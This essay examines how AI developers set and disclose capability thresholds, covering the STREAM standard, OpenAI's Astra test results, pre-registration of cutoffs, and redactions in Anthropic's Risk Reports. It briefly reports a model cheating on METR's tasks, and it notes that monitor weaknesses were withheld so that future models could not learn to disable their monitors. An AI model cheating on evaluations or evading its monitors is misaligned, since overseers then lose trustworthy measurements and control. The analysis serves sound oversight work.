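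International agreements have left the question open. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, because countries can warn each other about incidents without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

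### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

People who want governments to set the line often point to aviation and nuclear power, where regulators set numerical limits and manufacturers or operators must show that they comply. American nuclear regulators also use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues present this as a precedent for deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds.

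The comparison came up in February 2025, when the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI developers together with people from the aviation and nuclear industries at a summit in Paris. According to the OECD's account, participants saw two obstacles to copying these limits. Frontier models are new and constantly changing, so there is little data on past accidents. They are also general-purpose, so it is hard to list what could go wrong. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

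Aviation also differs from AI in that most of its limits concern parts that break by accident. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times and expect the next one to behave similarly. The danger from an AI model often comes from people who look for the weakest safeguard and switch methods when one fails, so past failure rates predict future ones less reliably.

These are strong objections about measuring risk, but they have less force against letting a regulator decide how much risk is acceptable. Participants at the Paris meeting recognised that setting any threshold involves answering the question "how safe is safe enough?" and so requires value judgements, which a precise number can hide. This is true whether a company or a government sets the threshold, and if nobody can measure the risk well, companies have that problem too.

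The British nuclear system uses two limits, which might suit AI better than a single one. Between the limit for unacceptable risk and the limit for broadly acceptable risk, operators have to keep reducing the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues favoured this structure for AI, rating each of its three parts between 0.90 and 1.25. But they were neutral (0.00) about a strict rule against releasing a system above a risk threshold, mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable.

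Uncertainty would make these limits hard to apply too. The two British limits are a factor of 100 apart. The range imagined earlier for Astra, 0.1% to 10%, also spans a factor of 100, and an estimate that rough would nearly always cross at least one of the limits. The regulator would then have to decide which end of the range counts. If the top has to be below the upper limit, a developer with poor evidence must add safeguards or run better tests. If only the bottom has to be below it, a developer can pass because its poor evidence makes the range wide.

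## What should be disclosed about a threshold?

Whoever sets a threshold, outsiders can't judge a result from a pass or fail alone. They also need to know how the threshold was chosen, how the developer scored the test and what it planned to do if the model crossed the threshold. California and New York require developers to publish frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, but a summary can leave most of this out.

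A more detailed standard, called STREAM, comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and it covers tests that put a fixed set of chemistry or biology questions to a model. It has 28 criteria, and a developer's report can meet each one fully, partly or not at all. The table compares it with eight things a reader needs to know:

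| What to disclose | Why it matters | Does STREAM require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cutoff | A score means little without it | Yes |
| Who chose it, and when | Someone who has seen the score can pick a cutoff to suit it | Only whether it came before the test |
| Its basis | Experts' measured scores deserve more weight than a guess | Yes |
| The scoring rule | Counting refusals differently can turn a pass into a fail | Yes |
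| The interval around the score | A narrow pass may be luck | Yes, with the number of runs |
| How testers drew out the model's full ability | Poor prompting can make a capable model look safe | Yes, in detail |
| What follows from crossing | Otherwise nobody can check that the developer did it | Mostly: the decision, and what evidence would have changed it |
| Changes since the last model | New questions or a new cutoff can hide progress, or look like it | Only departures from the test's usual method |

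Who chose the cutoff matters because a safety team and an executive trying to meet a release date may want different ones. OpenAI's framework describes the Safety Advisory Group's role, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes the framework for not explaining what criteria the group uses.

STREAM also recommends that developers disclose some useful items that are not in the table, including how long their staff had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. In a sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, three of eight safety staff object to the conclusion, and the report summarizes each objection and how the company dealt with it.

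The standard covers only how a test is reported, so a developer could meet every criterion with a useless test if the report gave readers enough detail to see that the test was useless.

### How well do developers comply?

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who co-wrote STREAM, used it to grade the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, but the reporting on individual tests met a smaller share. OpenAI's reporting on ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

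None of the three companies gave a sample question, fully described how it drew out the model's abilities, or said what specific results would have changed its conclusion. Other gaps would have been easy to fill. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for SecureBio's virology test but left out the experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite.

The virology test also shows that a scoring rule can hide a difference between models. OpenAI used an easier version in which the model picks a single answer. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio tested both models with its recommended method, in which the model must select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

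Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the industry average was probably lower. They also graded the reports by their own standard, although they let the companies comment on the grades. Some of the gaps have since closed. OpenAI now uses SecureBio's recommended scoring and publishes cutoffs for its biology tests, which Reed and colleagues had encouraged.

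A newer scheme, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), puts published results from many sources into a common format, so it can't supply a cutoff that a developer never published. Its designers hope to link it to separate records of audits and of plans registered before testing, once systems for keeping those records exist.

### A disclosure for Astra's virology test

OpenAI has published enough about Astra's virology test to fill in much of the list. These are the details in the text of the system card, with one addition from the card for GPT-5.6:

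| Item | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 31% | Nothing |
| Who and when | The GPT-5.6 card has the same cutoff | Who approved it, and the date |
| Basis | Estimated 80th percentile of 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1% | Why the 80th percentile; how long the experts had and what they could look up |
| Scoring rule | 322 questions, with credit only for choosing every true statement and no false one; 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct | How reliably OpenAI identifies refusals |
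| Interval | Nothing | The interval and the number of runs |
| Drawing out ability | A general statement that OpenAI tried various prompts and supporting software "where relevant" | The prompts, tools and limits for this test |
| What follows | Three of four results above their cutoffs led OpenAI to treat Astra as High | How many would have been enough |
| Changes | Nothing | Why the GPT-5.6 version had 350 questions |

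An outsider can work out some of this. The same calculation as for ProtocolQA gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 61% at its widest. The score can't have come from a single run, because 179 correct answers would give 55.59% and 180 would give 55.90%. Five complete runs would fit both published scores, with 898 correct answers and 118 refusals out of 1,610. But five is only a guess, and OpenAI could have stated the number of runs in a few words.

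The change in the questions is harder to deal with. OpenAI reported 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 350-question version, so Astra seems to have improved by 0.3 percentage points. If OpenAI simply removed 28 questions, Sol's score on the rest could be anywhere from about 52%, if it got all 28 right, to 60%, if it got them all wrong. Astra could be anywhere from four points better than Sol to more than four points worse. OpenAI cites the same expert scores for both versions. It also changed the AAV test from 1,000 sequences to 1,100 but kept the cutoff at 0.600.

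The missing rule for combining results matters most. GPT-5.6 also had three of four results above their cutoffs, and in both cases OpenAI suspected two of those three tests were saturated. Readers can't tell whether two results would have been enough. McCaslin and colleagues list five conditions in another of their sample answers, and raise the model's risk rating if at least three hold. Even if OpenAI prefers to use its judgement, it could publish what it would normally conclude from two results.

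Even with these gaps, a reader can be confident that Astra is above the cutoff in virology. In another test, Astra tried to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. OpenAI reports a score of 78.05%, which it describes as "still being below our indicative threshold" for High capability in AI self-improvement. The text doesn't give the threshold, so a reader can't be confident that Astra is below it.

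A score of 78.05% is 32 bugs out of 41. Astra would have needed one more bug to pass a threshold of 80%, or seven more to pass one of 95%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 91%, so it includes the lower threshold but not the higher one. Without knowing the threshold, a reader can't tell whether Astra came close to High on this test. The text mentions no threshold for the other four tests in this category, although OpenAI concluded that Astra was below High.

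### Choosing the cutoff first

Before a clinical trial begins, researchers normally record in a public register which outcome they will measure and how they will analyse it. Someone who tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one apparent effect, and without a public record could publish only that one. An AI developer is tempted to do the opposite and explain away a worrying result. After seeing a score of 45%, it could decide that 50% had always been the sensible cutoff, or that the questions the model got right were too easy.

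Pre-registration makes it visible when developers change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer revise its interpretation if it openly acknowledges the change. To get full credit under STREAM, the developer must disclose whether it registered its interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party such as a government AI institute.

OpenAI already gets some of this benefit by publishing cutoffs in each system card. Because the 31% figure appeared in the card for GPT-5.6, readers have no reason to suspect OpenAI of choosing it to suit Astra. But OpenAI published the cutoffs for its three new Critical biology tests together with Astra's scores, and the text doesn't make clear which came first. OpenAI had been working on replacement tests before it began testing Astra, which suggests that it didn't design the tests to suit Astra, but it could still have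 chosen the cutoffs after seeing the scores. Those cutoffs are now public and could serve as pre-registered ones for a later model, but OpenAI expects to change them.

The main practical difficulty is that tests become unreliable within months, so by the time the next model is ready, a developer may no longer trust the test for which it registered a cutoff. One solution is to register the cutoff shortly before the next model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) does this for a different problem, p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The paper piloted its method on 14 existing models, then registered its datasets, 11 configurations, rules for excluding outputs, and thresholds on 25 March 2026. It ran the main test on Grok 4.20, which came out after that date, and used five later models to check whether the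 result held up.

A developer could similarly try a new test on its current model, discard the test if the model already scores near the maximum, and otherwise register a cutoff for the next model. It would have to repeat this every few months, but setting a cutoff takes much less work than building a test. It could also register a method for setting cutoffs that would still apply after it replaced the test, such as using the 80th percentile score of at least 30 experts who answer the same questions as the model.

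Outside testers also face the problem that a company can change a model without changing its name. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires researchers to specify the model version, date of access and complete prompts before collecting data.

Anthropic thinks it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide a threshold, which is a good reason not to make a cutoff binding but a weaker reason to publish nothing. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, without committing to act on it. For its upper biology threshold, for example, Anthropic could have announced before testing Mythos 5.2 that savings of 30 working days would make it reconsider, and still have explained afterwards why 30 days turned out not to matter.

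### When is secrecy justified?

Publishing the cutoff on a capability test rarely helps people who want to misuse a model. For example, knowing that OpenAI's cutoff is 31% doesn't help anyone grow a virus. Publishing the test questions, or the prompts that got the model to answer them, might help someone do so. McCaslin and colleagues show how to publish a sample question with the pathogen and the laboratory steps blacked out, leaving enough for a reader to see how hard it is.

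However, a company has good reason to keep the cutoff in a live safeguard secret and let an outside tester confirm that the safeguard works. For example, if the company suspends accounts after five suspicious requests, an attacker who knows this will stop at four.

Developers might also train to the test or pick a favourable result. Suppose a test has 108 questions and a published cutoff of 54%, and a developer has five nearly identical versions of a model, each with a true success rate of exactly 54%. Each version has about an even chance of scoring below the cutoff. If the results were independent, at least one would do so 97% of the time, and the developer could release that one. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have been caught testing several versions of a model to get better scores on ordinary benchmarks.

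Hiding the cutoff from the public wouldn't prevent a developer from gaming the evaluation, since the developer usually chose the cutoff and already knows it. Keeping the test questions secret and making the developer report every version it tested would help more. When Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests, the legal limits were public, but the cheating depended on the cars' software recognizing that a test was under way.

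The objection about false precision is stronger. OpenAI gives Astra's virology score to two decimal places, although the margin of error is about five percentage points. A cutoff such as 0.60 can look like a measurement when it is partly a guess by experts. Publishing the margin of error and the basis for the cutoff addresses most of this problem, but some results are so uncertain that publishing a number may do more harm than good.

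METR (2026) estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a person would need. When METR discarded attempts in which the model had cheated, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks. The estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published these figures, warned that it didn't consider them robust, and relied on other evidence to conclude that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

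MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, won't publish each system's results for individual types of harm until it can give margins of error, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). It also keeps the attacks it used secret, but authorized auditors and researchers can see the complete records. It plans to publish one group of results because child-safety experts advised that those results would help organizations that respond to sexual exploitation.

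MLCommons's approach makes sense for a public comparison of companies' products, since readers would otherwise rank the products by differences that might be due to chance. METR's approach is better when someone has to decide whether a model is safe to release, because a very wide interval is important information, and an executive who saw only "71 hours" might think the question was settled.

### Redactions that someone can check

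When developers have good reasons for secrecy, they can show the full evidence to someone independent. Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive details if a third party has seen them and provides a statement for the report. OpenAI shared its detailed biological attack scenarios with selected outsiders for feedback, but not with the public.

Anthropic's published rules allow it to remove material from its Risk Reports for reasons that include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Few thresholds would qualify for redaction on these grounds. OpenAI's threshold for the debugging test, for instance, is presumably a percentage, and publishing it wouldn't reveal anything about the bugs.

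In a full external review, the reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the report's reasoning and on whether the redactions were reasonable. The reviewer must also disclose whether any redacted material is important to a disagreement with Anthropic, so the public can learn that the material matters without seeing it. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

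However, a review is mandatory only if two conditions are both met. The first is that the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The second is that the redactions are so significant that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess the report's conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Trust decide whether the second condition is met. The Trust can also request a review at any time. It is unclear whether Anthropic's November finding about the research threshold meets the first condition, because the finding didn't concern a particular model.

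Anthropic has so far sought more review than these conditions require. For the pilot sabotage report, METR (2025) saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further evidence, and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) also received the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's February Risk Report lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version of that report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers try to indicate where their conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the review discussed, so outside reviewers can also improve a report.

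The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Risk Reports but now credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. Anthropic acknowledged gaps in how it monitors its models but described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This is an unusual but good reason for secrecy, since a future model trained on a description of how to disable its monitor might do so.

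After Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, by contrast, readers could see METR's estimate of the acceleration but had to trust METR's judgment of how strong the evidence was.
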